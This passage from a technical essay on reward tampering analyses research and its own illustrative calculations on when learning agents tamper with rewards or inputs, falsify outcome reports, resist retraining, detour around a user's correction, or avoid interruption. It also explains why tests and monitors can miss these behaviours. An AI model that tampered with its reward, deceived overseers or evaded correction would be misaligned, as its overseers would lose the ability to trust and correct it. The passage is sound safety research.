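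Cohen and colleagues assume an advanced agent that has a learned goal and plans in an unknown environment. They also assume that the agent can come up with the signal model, doesn't start with a strong bias toward the task model, and finds it worthwhile to test the difference. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, adds two more assumptions. The agent needs a rich enough range of actions, for which internet access may suffice, and an advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent at any game that can be won. These two concern whether the agent could take control of its reward against human resistance, and the ambiguity doesn't depend on them.

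Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches to avoiding the problem and their biggest concerns with them. A myopic agent counts only near-term reward. An imitation learner copies people instead of maximizing anything. A quantilizer picks at random among the better actions from some trusted source, such as human behavior, instead of taking the best one. A risk-averse agent avoids plans that might turn out badly. An agent using inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from what people do.

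Risk aversion, for instance, can help while the agent still considers both models plausible, because holding up the card achieves nothing if the task model is true. After one successful trial with the card, the task model no longer fits the data, so risk aversion stops helping. A risk-averse agent would have to avoid that first trial.

Another reply, which Hear This Idea also discusses, is that training may not produce an agent that pursues reward at all. This objection has some force for a network that was trained with reward but doesn't explicitly search for high reward. It has much less force for the planners discussed here, because their code searches for the plan with the highest predicted score.

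A designer can also reject the premise that the agent must learn its goal from rewards. In the interview, Cohen is skeptical of telling the agent to make the world better, because no one has a clear method for turning a sentence into a rule for choosing actions. A reward program with query access is such a rule, at least for tasks someone can program. The planner no longer has to guess whether rocks or reward signals count, because the program counts rocks. But it counts them in a decoded image or an internal state, so the learned model still determines whether "rock in the goal area" refers to a rock or to a picture that looks like one.

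### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Even a perfect copy of the reward program gives the same score to a diamond and to a convincing picture of one. Falsifying the function's inputs to exploit this, as the self-driving car did with its GPS fault, is called *input tampering*. Everitt and Hutter list a real case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand so that it looked to a person as if the robot were holding the object.

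In the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles next to it. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles let the agent add fake diamonds or fake rocks to its view, and these stay in view wherever it goes. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

Fixing an index worked for the reward function, but it doesn't easily carry over to the observation process. In principle, the agent could score future states with its current observation process, as it was before any tampering. But this process depends on light, lenses and everything in front of them. Everitt and Hutter point out that it is usually complex and outside the designer's control, so a designer can't give the agent a copy to query.

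One theoretical answer is to base the reward on the whole history of observations and actions. Such a function can reward the agent only when it follows a particular policy, which in the small gridworld is to move one step up, move one step right, and then stop. The agent gains nothing from fetching the fake diamonds because that requires leaving the route. But someone who can write this function already knows the solution and could program the agent to carry it out.

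Everitt and Hutter see more promise in Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on the agent's model of the world. A *belief state* $B_t$ is the summary of past observations from which the agent predicts future ones. It can be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. The reward is then computed from the belief state, as $R(B_t;\Theta)$. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can still remember where the real diamond is, and it needs this memory to predict what it will see if it removes the picture. The agent therefore has a reason to represent the real diamond in its belief state, and a reward function that uses this part of the belief state gives no reward for the picture.

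This seems to give the agent a reason to deceive itself, like a person who enters a machine that makes life seem perfect. Everitt and Hutter instead have the agent score plans using its current beliefs about the future, not the beliefs it would hold then. If its model is accurate, the agent predicts that tampering with its own beliefs will leave the goal area empty, so it gives that plan a low score.

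A learned planner can lose this distinction. Suppose training teaches the world model to predict the internal state that the network will compute after the next observation. If the network mistakes fake diamonds for real ones when they come into view, an accurate prediction of that state includes the mistake, so the planner ends up scoring its future beliefs.

The solution also fails if the reward function misinterprets some belief states, because the agent can collect reward by entering them. Everitt and Hutter classify this as gaming the reward function. They find it somewhat reassuring that if the agent leaves its predictive model alone, the relation between states and beliefs stays stable and is interpretable "at least in principle". The beliefs must also contain the relevant information. If no observation ever distinguishes a real diamond from a fake one, the belief state need not distinguish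 them either.

Further training can cause a more gradual failure by changing how the network represents the same belief. In Everitt and Hutter's example, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 is a real diamond in the goal area, state 2 is a picture of one on the lens, and the reward function returns the first number. With the first model, the agent receives 0.9 when it is 90% confident that the diamond is real. If retraining turns the first model into the second, while the world and the reward function stay the same, that belief receives only 0.1, and the agent receives the most reward when it is certain that it is seeing the picture.

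A TI-considering agent may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, which could make it resist retraining. A TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive, but it still misbehaves after retraining if nobody updates the reward function to match the new model. Everitt and Hutter suggest letting the reward function keep learning as the representation changes, although each new round of learning can introduce corrupted data.

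### How clean a learned split gets

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) test whether training can separate the features that should determine a reward from the rest in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They study reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. A reward model may give higher scores to longer or more flattering answers even when they are no better. Earlier methods could suppress a feature like length if the designer named it in advance, and Yang and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't require this.

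Their system splits the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The reward output sees only the part called causal, $z^c$. The non-causal part, $z^{nc}$, is supposed to hold everything irrelevant. Several pressures keep the parts separate during training:

- A penalty limits how much information $z^c$ can carry, so that it keeps mainly what helps predict people's preferences.
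- A second output tries to predict preferences from $z^{nc}$, and the system changes the representation to make this output fail.
- A decoder must be able to rebuild the original representation from both parts together, which prevents the system from throwing information away.

Yang and colleagues report that their reward models were more robust on mathematical and dialogue tasks, were less sensitive to length and flattery, and gave better results when used to train language models. They did not study reward tampering, but they aim for a condition similar to the one on the checklist, that the reward should not change when only an irrelevant feature changes.

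Their method approaches this condition without guaranteeing it. The cut between $z^{nc}$ and the reward output is exact, because no direct connection exists between them. Control over what the encoder puts into $z^c$ is only partial, since the training objective balances five terms with four adjustable weights. The term that limits $z^c$ matters most for tampering, because the reward parameter does harm when it enters $z^c$. But this limit favors whatever predicts the training labels. If some labels come from a tampered reward process, the diamond tile helps predict them, so training can lead the encoder to include the tile in $z^c$ as causal.

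Agents that write machine-learning programs have the opposite problem, because a model of the whole outcome can lose the part that matters for reward. Running one candidate program can take hours, so some systems ask a language model to predict which of two programs would do better. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, report that these predictions are about 60% accurate. They trained a model on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results to pick the better program directly, without first predicting how the run would go. It chose correctly in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, and in 71.5% of the pairs where neither program had appeared in training.

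They also show with a small calculation how a model that fits its data can mislead a planner. Each of two candidates produces one bit that records success, followed by ten irrelevant bits, like the progress messages in a log. For candidate 1, success has a probability of 0.8, and each irrelevant bit is 1 with a probability of 0.1. For candidate 2 the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. The world model is too simple to treat the bits differently and must use one rate for all 11. The best fits are

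$$\frac{0.8 + 10 \times 0.1}{11} \approx 0.16 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.3 + 10 \times 0.9}{11} \approx 0.85.$$

The planner treats these rates as chances of success and picks candidate 2 every time, which lowers its expected reward by 0.5. When the same model is fitted to the success bit alone, the planner picks candidate 1. A larger network could avoid this particular mistake, but a similar one could occur with an image of the gridworld, since only a few of its pixels show whether the diamond is real.

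This complicates the choice among the three constructions. Lee and colleagues' theorem on the error of a predicted score has one term for the simulated run, which grows with the number of stages, and another for the evaluator. An exact reward program removes only the evaluator term. Predicting the reward directly avoids the simulation error, and was more accurate in their experiments. But it resembles the learned reward predictor, the construction most exposed to tampering. Lee and colleagues label each pair of programs by test score. If a program had achieved the higher score by altering the scorer, they would have labeled it the winner, and the model would have learned to rank similar programs higher.

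## Calculate how large a leak makes tampering worthwhile

A reward predictor that has seen only 20 tampered steps may predict any value $p$ between 1 and 3 points per step for the tampered board. The plan to visit the tile and then deliver both rocks and the diamond scores $12p$, and the plan to go straight to the rocks scores 28. The agent visits the tile if $p$ is above 2.33, which is two-thirds of the way from the current function's 1 point to the altered function's 3. With a smaller leak, it goes straight to the rocks, as it would with no leak.

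### The break-even leak

We can find this break-even point for any planner whose cut is incomplete. The calculation is an illustration, not a published theorem. Suppose the planner should score every future board with the current parameter $\Theta_k$, but in fact scores the board at time $t$ as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R(S_t;\Theta_k) + \varepsilon\,R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

The leak size $\varepsilon$ is the weight that the planner still gives to the future, changeable reward function. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the planner is the exact current-reward-function agent that Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna describe, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is a standard agent.

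Now compare two plans. The working plan leaves the reward function alone, so $\Theta_t$ equals $\Theta_k$ throughout and the leak makes no difference to its score, $W$. The tampering plan changes the parameter. By the current function it is worth $W - C$, where the *tampering cost* $C$ is the reward that the plan gives up. By the altered function it is worth $W - C + G$, where the *tampering gain* $G$ is how much more the altered function pays for the same plan. The planner mixes the two:

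$$(1-\varepsilon)(W - C) + \varepsilon(W - C + G) = W - C + \varepsilon G.$$

Tampering thus changes the planned value by $\varepsilon G - C$, and the planner prefers it when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{C}{G}.$$

Both $C$ and $G$ describe a whole plan, including what the agent does after tampering. Each way of tampering has its own threshold, and the planner tampers once the leak exceeds the lowest one. In the gridworld, $C = 28 - 12 = 16$ and $G = 36 - 12 = 24$, which gives the threshold of two-thirds above. It is high because little time remains, the altered function gives only slightly more reward, and the plan includes delivering a diamond, which the current function penalizes.

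### A hundred steps of work

In other tasks, a much smaller leak is enough. Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and earns 1 point for each step of work. Tampering takes 2 steps, in which it earns nothing. Afterwards it does the same work as before, but the altered function gives it 10 points a step. The tampering plan is worth 98 by the current function, so $C = 2$, and 980 by the altered function, so $G = 980 - 98 = 882$. The threshold is $2/882$, or about 0.0023, so the planner can tamper even when it gives the current function more than 99.7% of the weight.

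| Steps left | Altered pay per step | Steps that tampering takes | $C$ | $G$ | Threshold $C/G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 882 | 0.0023 |
| 200 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1,782 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 2 (capped) | 2 | 2 | 98 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 (any positive leak) |

Doubling the remaining time halves the threshold, since the loss from tampering occurs once and the gain recurs at every later step. Short tests can therefore easily miss a leak. With a leak of 0.01, the agent in the example tampers only if at least 25 steps remain. It would never tamper in 20-step test episodes, however many were run, but would tamper at the start of a 100-step episode.

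The size of the reward matters as much as the time. If the altered function could give a million points a step, the threshold would be about two in a hundred million, and if it could give unlimited reward, no positive leak would be safe. Capping the reward at 2 points raises the threshold about ninefold. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same comparison of gain and loss for an agent that makes paperclips and gets its reward from a sensor. The designer caps that reward at a high estimate of what honest production could achieve. The cap limits the gain from tampering without changing the loss in production, and in some cases this is enough to suppress tampering. That agent depends fully on the sensor, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1$, so the cap has to bring $G$ below $C$. A much looser cap is enough for an agent with a small leak.

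The risk of being caught also raises the threshold. If there is a 5% chance that someone sees the agent tampering and switches it off, the tampering plan is worth $0.95 \times 98 = 93.1$ by the current function, so $C$ rises to 6.9. $G$ falls slightly, to 838, and the threshold becomes 0.0082, which is still less than one percent.

The single number $\varepsilon$ is a simplification. A neural network can respond strongly to a changed parameter in some states and not at all in others. In that case each future step has its own leak $\varepsilon_t$, and the planner tampers when

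$$\sum_t \varepsilon_t\,\bigl[R(S_t;\Theta_t) - R(S_t;\Theta_k)\bigr] > C,$$

where the sum runs over the steps of the tampering plan. Only the leak in the states that the plan visits matters, not the average over all states.

### The value moves smoothly and the choice jumps

Does a small leak cause only a small problem? For the planned value it does. In the 100-step example, with tampering again taking 2 steps, the scores change as follows:

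| Leak $\varepsilon$ | Score of working | Score of tampering | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.00 | works |
| 0.0010 | 100 | 98.88 | works |
| 0.0022 | 100 | 99.94 | works |
| 0.0023 | 100 | 100.03 | tampers |
| 0.0100 | 100 | 106.82 | tampers |

Between the third and fourth rows, the best available score rises by 0.03 points and the agent's behavior changes completely. The incentive to tamper, $\varepsilon G - C$, is linear in $\varepsilon$, but the agent takes whichever action scores highest, so its behavior switches abruptly when the incentive becomes positive.

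*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a bound for Markov decision processes in general, with endless episodes and a discount factor $\gamma$. If two reward functions never differ by more than $d$, the value of taking any given action and then behaving optimally differs by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. A leak of 0.001 toward a function that gives 9 points more changes the reward by at most 0.009, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it changes these values by at most 0.9 points. The paper also proves that where two actions are tied, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the agent from one to the other.

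Xu studies language models, where ties are common because many different answers can be correct. Designers deliberately use these ties when they add a small length penalty to move a model from long correct answers to short ones. Xu also uses ties to explain deceptive reasoning and disobeyed instructions in trained models. This explanation is plausible but much harder to establish than the theorem, because a trained model is not an exact maximizer.

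A TI-ignoring agent with an exact model is indifferent to self-modification by design. The 2016 proof shows that a self-modification doesn't affect a plan's value if it leaves the plan's moves in the world unchanged, so $C = 0$ and the threshold is 0. This indifference makes the agent easy to correct, but it also means that any leak favoring tampering is enough to make the agent tamper when doing so doesn't otherwise lower its score. Suppose the switch for the altered function lies on the agent's way and takes no time to press. Without a leak, the agent scores 100 whether or not it presses the switch, so it may do either. With a leak of one in a million, pressing it scores 100.0009, and an exact maximizer presses it every time.

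Where tampering does lose the user points, the two planning assumptions can lead to very different thresholds. Suppose the altered function instead gives 10 points for every step, whatever the agent does. A TI-ignoring planner assumes it will keep working after tampering, so it still calculates $C = 2$ and a threshold of 0.0023. But once it has tampered, it plans with the altered function, which gives as many points for idleness as for work. If it then stops working, the user loses all 100 points, not the 2 it planned for. A TI-considering planner that foresees this idleness calculates $C = 100$ and $G = 980$, so it leaves the reward function alone until the leak exceeds 0.10.

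### Ordinary errors in the world model

A learned world model also makes mistakes unrelated to the reward function, and these reduce the margin between working and tampering. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how much they can change a plan's value. Let $\eta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states in a single step, across all states and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the episode lasts $H$ steps.

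After $t$ steps, the model's forecast and the real course of events have come apart with a probability of at most $t\eta$. If they have, the reward at that step can be wrong by at most $R_{\max}$. Adding this up over the episode gives

$$\eta R_{\max}\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (H-1)) = \eta R_{\max}\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2} \approx \frac{\eta R_{\max} H^2}{2}.$$

If the predicted rewards are also off by up to $r$ at each step, the bound grows by $rH$.

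Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this calculation can misplace more probability than there is. For $\eta = 0.05$, $H = 100$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, it allows an error of 247.5 points in a plan that can't earn more than 100. By tracking how much of the two forecasts still overlaps, they replace it with

$$H - \frac{1-(1-\eta)^H}{\eta},$$

which gives about 80 points. For very small $\eta$ the two bounds almost coincide, so the improvement doesn't help a designer whose margin is only a few points.

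To turn the bound into a condition on the choice, suppose that the model's score for every plan is off by at most $B$. In the worst case it underrates the best plan by $B$ and overrates a rival by $B$. The best plan still wins if its true lead is greater than $2B$. In the example, working leads tampering by $C - \varepsilon G$, so the agent is certain to keep working if

$$C - \varepsilon G > 2B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{C - 2B}{G}.$$

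With $C = 2$, the value error $B$ must stay below 1 even without a leak. Over 100 steps, this requires $\eta$ to be below $1/4950$, or about 0.0002. With a leak of 0.001, the lead shrinks to 1.12 points, and $\eta$ must be below about 0.00011. A model would have to be this accurate for every state and action, including ones the agent has never tried. That seems hard to establish for a neural network trained on camera images.

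An agent that fails this condition may still not tamper. The lemma allows for errors that all point in the least favorable direction, and Lobel and Parr construct a case in which they do. In practice, many errors affect working and tampering alike and leave their ranking unchanged. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) separates prediction error that all candidate plans share from error that differs between them. It defines a "decision-relevant residual" and proves that the planner picks the right candidate if the gap between the two best exceeds twice this residual. For tampering, the residual is more useful than overall accuracy, because an equal error on both plans does no harm, while a leak raises the score of only one.

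Lee and colleagues prove a related theorem for planners that simulate a run in $H$ stages and score only the final result, such as the predicted test score of a program. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each simulated stage misplaces at most a share $\eta$ of the probability, whatever state it starts from, and the evaluator is off by at most $e$ for any result. The predicted score is then off by at most

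$$\min\{1, H\eta\} + e.$$

The error grows with $H$ instead of $H^2$ because the reward counts only once. If this bound is $B$, choosing the candidate with the highest score loses at most $2B$, and loses nothing if the gap between the two best candidates is greater than $2B$. With 10 stages, $\eta = 0.01$ and $e = 0.02$, $B$ is 0.12, so a gap above 0.24 guarantees no loss.

$\eta$ and $e$ are worst-case errors, not averages, so a few memorized tampered rewards are enough to make $e$ large. This makes the theorem safe to rely on but hard to apply, because a designer has to search for the worst error, which is harder than measuring an average.

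### Search picks out the lucky errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a high score is partly the result of a favorable error. The chosen plan's score therefore tends to be too high, even when errors average zero over a random sample of plans. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse.

The winner's curse appears even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that tests a proposed change to itself and keeps the change if the measured effect is positive. Suppose the change actually makes the system 1 point worse, and the measurement error is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. About 16% of such changes pass, and their measured effects are too high by 1.53 points on average.

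When there are many ways to tamper, the model is more likely to overrate at least one of them enough for the agent to choose it. Suppose the 100-step example has no leak and the model correctly scores the working plan at 100. There are 1,000 different ways to tamper, each really worth 98, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Each tampering plan has about a 0.2% chance of scoring above 100, but the chance that at least one does is 88%. The agent therefore has an 88% chance of tampering, even though the reward function has no leak and the model's errors aren't biased toward either kind of plan. The highest score among the tampering plans is about 100.3 on average.

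With a leak, this happens with fewer plans. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, less than half the break-even value, each tampering plan is worth 98.88 to the planner, and 50 such plans give a 94% chance that at least one scores above 100. The threshold $C/G$ is therefore an upper limit for a planner with no other errors, and a planner that searches widely with a noisy model can tamper when the leak is well below it.

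In reality there are also many versions of the working plan, and search overrates the best of those too. The two overestimates cancel only if the model's errors are about equally large for both kinds of plan. The errors are probably larger for tampering, because the agent has practiced working and has little or no experience of tampering. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that use visual world models, likewise describes searches that start from demonstrated behavior as staying where the errors are smaller.

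*Search or Scoring?* also gives a general bound. With $N$ candidates and errors of typical size $\sigma$, the chosen plan is on average worse than the best one by at most

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.7$ and $N = 1000$, this is 5.2 points. If the candidates' real scores are nearly equal and the errors are independent and normal, the winner's predicted score exceeds its real score by about half that amount. The logarithm grows slowly, so searching ten times as many candidates adds little to the gap. But where $\sigma$ is large, a larger search mostly raises the predicted score and hardly changes the real one.

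The theorem assumes that the errors have mean zero and are independent of the real outcomes, and that the choice of candidates doesn't depend on the errors. Reward tampering makes each of these assumptions doubtful. A leak raises the scores of all profitable tampering plans together, so its error doesn't have mean zero. Many planners work in rounds, generating new candidates near the ones that scored best, which concentrates the search where errors raise the scores.

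Near-ties between plans worsen the problem. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* observes that the last round of such a search consists largely of plans that are almost equally good, and that the planner then picks the one with the most favorable error. A TI-ignoring agent has many near-ties, since every working plan may have a copy that also changes the reward function without lowering the plan's score.

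Searching through more candidates is also a poor substitute for a better judge. In an idealized model with normally distributed errors, Lee and colleagues compare a judge that picks the better of two computer programs 61.5% of the time with one that does so 79.4% of the time. The weaker judge would need 907 candidates to find a program as good as the one the stronger judge finds among 8.

### A veto tolerates more contamination

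For a planner that adds up rewards, even a small leak can make tampering worthwhile, because a small weight can multiply a very large gain. A safeguard that compares a score with a fixed threshold behaves differently, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) calculates how much unreliable training signal such a safeguard can withstand. The title refers to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that machines should care about people as a mother cares about her child.

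In Balogh's small world, people ask for water, which may be poisoned, and the agent can serve them, replace the water or earn reward from a task of its own. A learned "care measure" gives each action a value between 0 and 1. Its training labels are 1 if the person comes to no harm, 0.2 if the agent fails to serve a request in time and 0 if the person is poisoned. The agent picks the most rewarding action among those with a value of at least ½, if there are any.

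Now let a share $f$ of the training weight come from a source that ignores what happens to the person and always gives the label $\lambda$. If the correct label is $\ell$, the measure converges to $(1-f)\ell + f\lambda$. For $\lambda$ greater than $\ell$, a harmful action reaches the bar when

$$f \geq \frac{\tfrac12 - \ell}{\lambda - \ell}.$$

For a source that always reports that everything is fine, $\lambda = 1$. The veto on missed requests then fails at $f = 0.375$, and the veto on poisoning at $f = 0.5$. The theorem assumes that the measure is a table with a separate entry for each situation and action, that training keeps updating every relevant entry, that the weights are fixed, and that the steps are not too large. It doesn't extend to neural networks in general, and Balogh constructs a network that gets stuck at 0.4185 for every input. But the networks Balogh trained did fail within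 0.003 of the predicted shares.

As the leak grows, the measured value changes smoothly, but the agent's decisions change abruptly. In a further experiment, when a quarter of the signal came from the source that approves everything, the value for a missed request doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, but no decision changed. At a share of 0.35, the value reached 0.48 and the veto still held. At 0.40, the veto failed after 27 updates. Across the four shares from 0.40 to 0.55, another 129 to 535 updates passed before the agent made more than one wrong choice in a thousand, because its policy first had to discover the newly permitted action, so a test of its behavior during this interval would have found almost nothing wrong.

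The veto tolerates a contaminated share of 37.5%, while the planner in the 100-step example tolerates a leak of 0.23%. The veto does better because its labels can't exceed 1, it doesn't add them up over time, and the agent's own reward never enters the comparison. Balogh also analyzes a gate without a fixed bar, which multiplies the value of a harmful action by a small factor. A large enough reward always defeats this gate. With a factor of 0.5, a single reward of more than 36 is enough. With 0.01 it takes 3,391, and with one millionth about 34 million. The planner has the same weakness, because a small weight only raises the gain needed to make tampering worthwhile.

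These figures apply to a source that the agent doesn't control. Balogh also gave the agent a "hide" action, which leaves the person unserved and falsifies the report of the outcome. An agent whose measure was learned from the reports gave hiding a value of 1.00 and hid at almost every step. It caused 0.264 harmful events per step, about 22 times the unavoidable level, while the reports showed none. An agent whose measure was learned from the person's observed state stayed at the unavoidable level. Balogh notes that learning from observed state would not help if the agent could falsify the relief itself.

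### A missing theorem for partial cuts

No published theorem appears to bound the loss of a current-reward-function agent whose causal path is only partly cut. The closest results are in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020), which makes the realistic agent of the 2016 paper imperfect in several ways. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 an agent can earn at most 100 points.

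If the agent's utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 points. If its predictions misplace up to 1% of the probability at each step, the bound on its loss is 99.5 points, which guarantees almost nothing. Neither bound gets worse over time, because an agent that optimizes perfectly has no reason to install a successor it considers worse.

An agent that optimizes imperfectly has no such protection. Suppose its plan falls short of the best one by 0.01 points in total, measured from the start. Discounting shrinks later losses in that total, so the loss measured at step $t$ can be as large as $0.01/0.99^{\,t-1}$ points. After about 900 steps, this limit is high enough for the agent to lose everything. Tětek and colleagues show that such a decline can occur, though they don't claim that every imperfect agent will suffer it.

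All these bounds assume that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs respond to self-modification. This amounts to assuming an exact cut, so the theorems cover an imperfect agent with a perfect cut, but not an agent with a leaky one. A leak still puts an agent in a position much like that of the imperfect optimizer. Judged by its current reward function, a planner with a leak expects to lose at most $\varepsilon G$ by tampering, because otherwise it would have kept working. In the 100-step example with a leak of 0.0025, this is at most 2.2 points out of 100. The limit applies to the loss the plan forecasts, and the altered function stays in force from then on.

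## Check whether the agent still ignores changes to its future goals

A TI-ignoring agent can lose its guarantee even when the leak $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. The agent is indifferent to correction because it falsely predicts that its later actions will still serve its present reward function. Training that makes it better at predicting its own behavior therefore works against the design. Everitt and Hutter say that optimizing such a hypothetical objective may constrain the training procedure, but they don't say how.

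Whether the planner keeps the false forecast depends on where it gets its later actions. A planner that tries out complete policies doesn't predict those actions. Its world model only has to predict the results of actions, such as pushing a rock, and accurate predictions do no harm. But long searches take a lot of computation, so many planners simulate a few steps and use a neural network to estimate the reward for the rest of the episode. If engineers train this network on past episodes, it can learn that few rocks reached the goal area after a visit to the user. The planner's scores then reflect the change of goal, even though no one programmed it to consider one.

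### The price of avoiding a correction

A simple calculation, again an illustration and not a published theorem, shows how much weight the planner can give to the truth about its later actions before it stops ignoring changes to its future goals. Let $\lambda$ be the weight it gives to the truth, and $1-\lambda$ the weight it gives to the assumption that those actions will keep serving its present goal. The planner scores every future board with the current reward function, so switching to a more generous function would not raise its score.

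Suppose the agent's route leads past the user, who will correct its reward function. If the agent kept its goal, the route would be worth $W$. Because the agent will change its behavior after the correction, the route is really worth only $W - L$ by the current function. The planner mixes the two:

$$(1-\lambda)W + \lambda(W-L) = W - \lambda L.$$

The planner will therefore pay up to $\lambda L$ to avoid the correction. If a detour around the user costs $D$, the planner takes it when $\lambda > D/L$. For $L = 50$ and $D = 2$, the threshold is 0.04. With $W = 100$, the scores are:

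| Weight $\lambda$ | Route past the user | Detour | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98 | meets the user |
| 0.02 | 99 | 98 | meets the user |
| 0.04 | 98 | 98 | either |
| 0.10 | 95 | 98 | avoids the user |
| 1 | 50 | 98 | avoids the user |

The last row is the TI-considering agent. It gains by switching to a reward function that gives higher rewards if the leak is in $\varepsilon$, but by keeping its current one if the leak is in $\lambda$. Monitoring for suspiciously high rewards would not reveal the second case.

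The loss $L$ grows with the time left and with the size of the correction. A minor adjustment with $L = 1$ never justifies a detour that loses 2 points. A correction that reverses the goal early in a long episode might have $L = 500$, which lowers the threshold to 0.004. The agent thus has the strongest reason to avoid the corrections that would change its behavior most, which are the ones a user needs when the reward function is badly wrong. If the detour loses no points, any positive $\lambda$ is enough for the agent to take it.

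Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes the general point that an agent with a settled goal benefits from a lower chance of being overridden wherever an override would leave it worse off. Clark adds that this gives the agent an incentive to lower the chance only if it can do so without losing more than it gains. In the calculation, that means a detour that loses the agent less than $\lambda L$.

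The same leak also makes the agent more careful with its reward function. In the earlier choice between crossing the diamond tile and walking around it, $L = 28 - 14 = 14$ and $D = 28 - 24 = 4$, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 0.29 walks around. But a designer who gets this protection from $\lambda$ also gets an agent that resists correction, because both effects come from the same forecast.

### Safe interruption

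The idea of leaving later changes out of the plan comes from research on interrupting robots. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The robot may learn from this that going outside brings little reward, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

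Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. After a history $h$, the agent acts according to

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy the operator imposes, and $I(h)$, between 0 and 1, specifies when to interrupt. The factor $\theta_t$ starts below 1 so that interruptions don't stop the agent from exploring, and approaches 1 over time.

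The policy $\pi$ is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some such sequence of $\theta_t$ lets the agent learn, from a history full of interruptions, to act optimally for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again.

An agent can fail by avoiding states where it might be interrupted, as in this example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, $a$ gives a reward of 1 again, but an operator can force the agent to take $b$, which gives no reward there. Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ and always choosing $b$ is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. If the operator interrupts at least half of the time, choosing $a$ is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes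 the interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, where the operator never interrupts it.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two standard learning algorithms behave differently in this example. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, both move the old estimate toward a new target. They differ in the action they assume for the next state $s'$:

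$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning uses the next action with the highest value in its table, whether or not the agent took it. Sarsa uses $a_{t+1}$, the action the agent took.

Suppose the agent chooses $a$ in the first state, and the operator then forces $b$ in the second. Once Q-learning has learned that $a$ is worth 2 in the second state, its target is $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, the same as without the interruption. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action instead. That action gives an immediate reward of 0 and leads to a state worth at most 2, so its value is at most $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and Sarsa's target is at most 1.5. If the operator interrupts half of the visits, Sarsa's estimate for $a$ averages at most 1.75, and the agent comes to prefer $b$. Sarsa's code doesn't refer to operators, but interruptions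 still affect what it learns because its own later behavior is part of its training data.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also repair Sarsa with a small change: their version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the learning target from the agent's own policy, without the interruption. The positive results assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, bounded rewards, suitably shrinking learning rates, and endless exploration of every action in every state. These results hold in the limit of learning, so an agent may still be biased at any particular time. They ran no experiments and left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safe in the same way.

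### When others change the agent's actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to other changes between the action an agent selects and the action it executes. It adds one function to an ordinary MDP, $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, a supervisor can make the agent's freedom in one state depend on what it would do in others.

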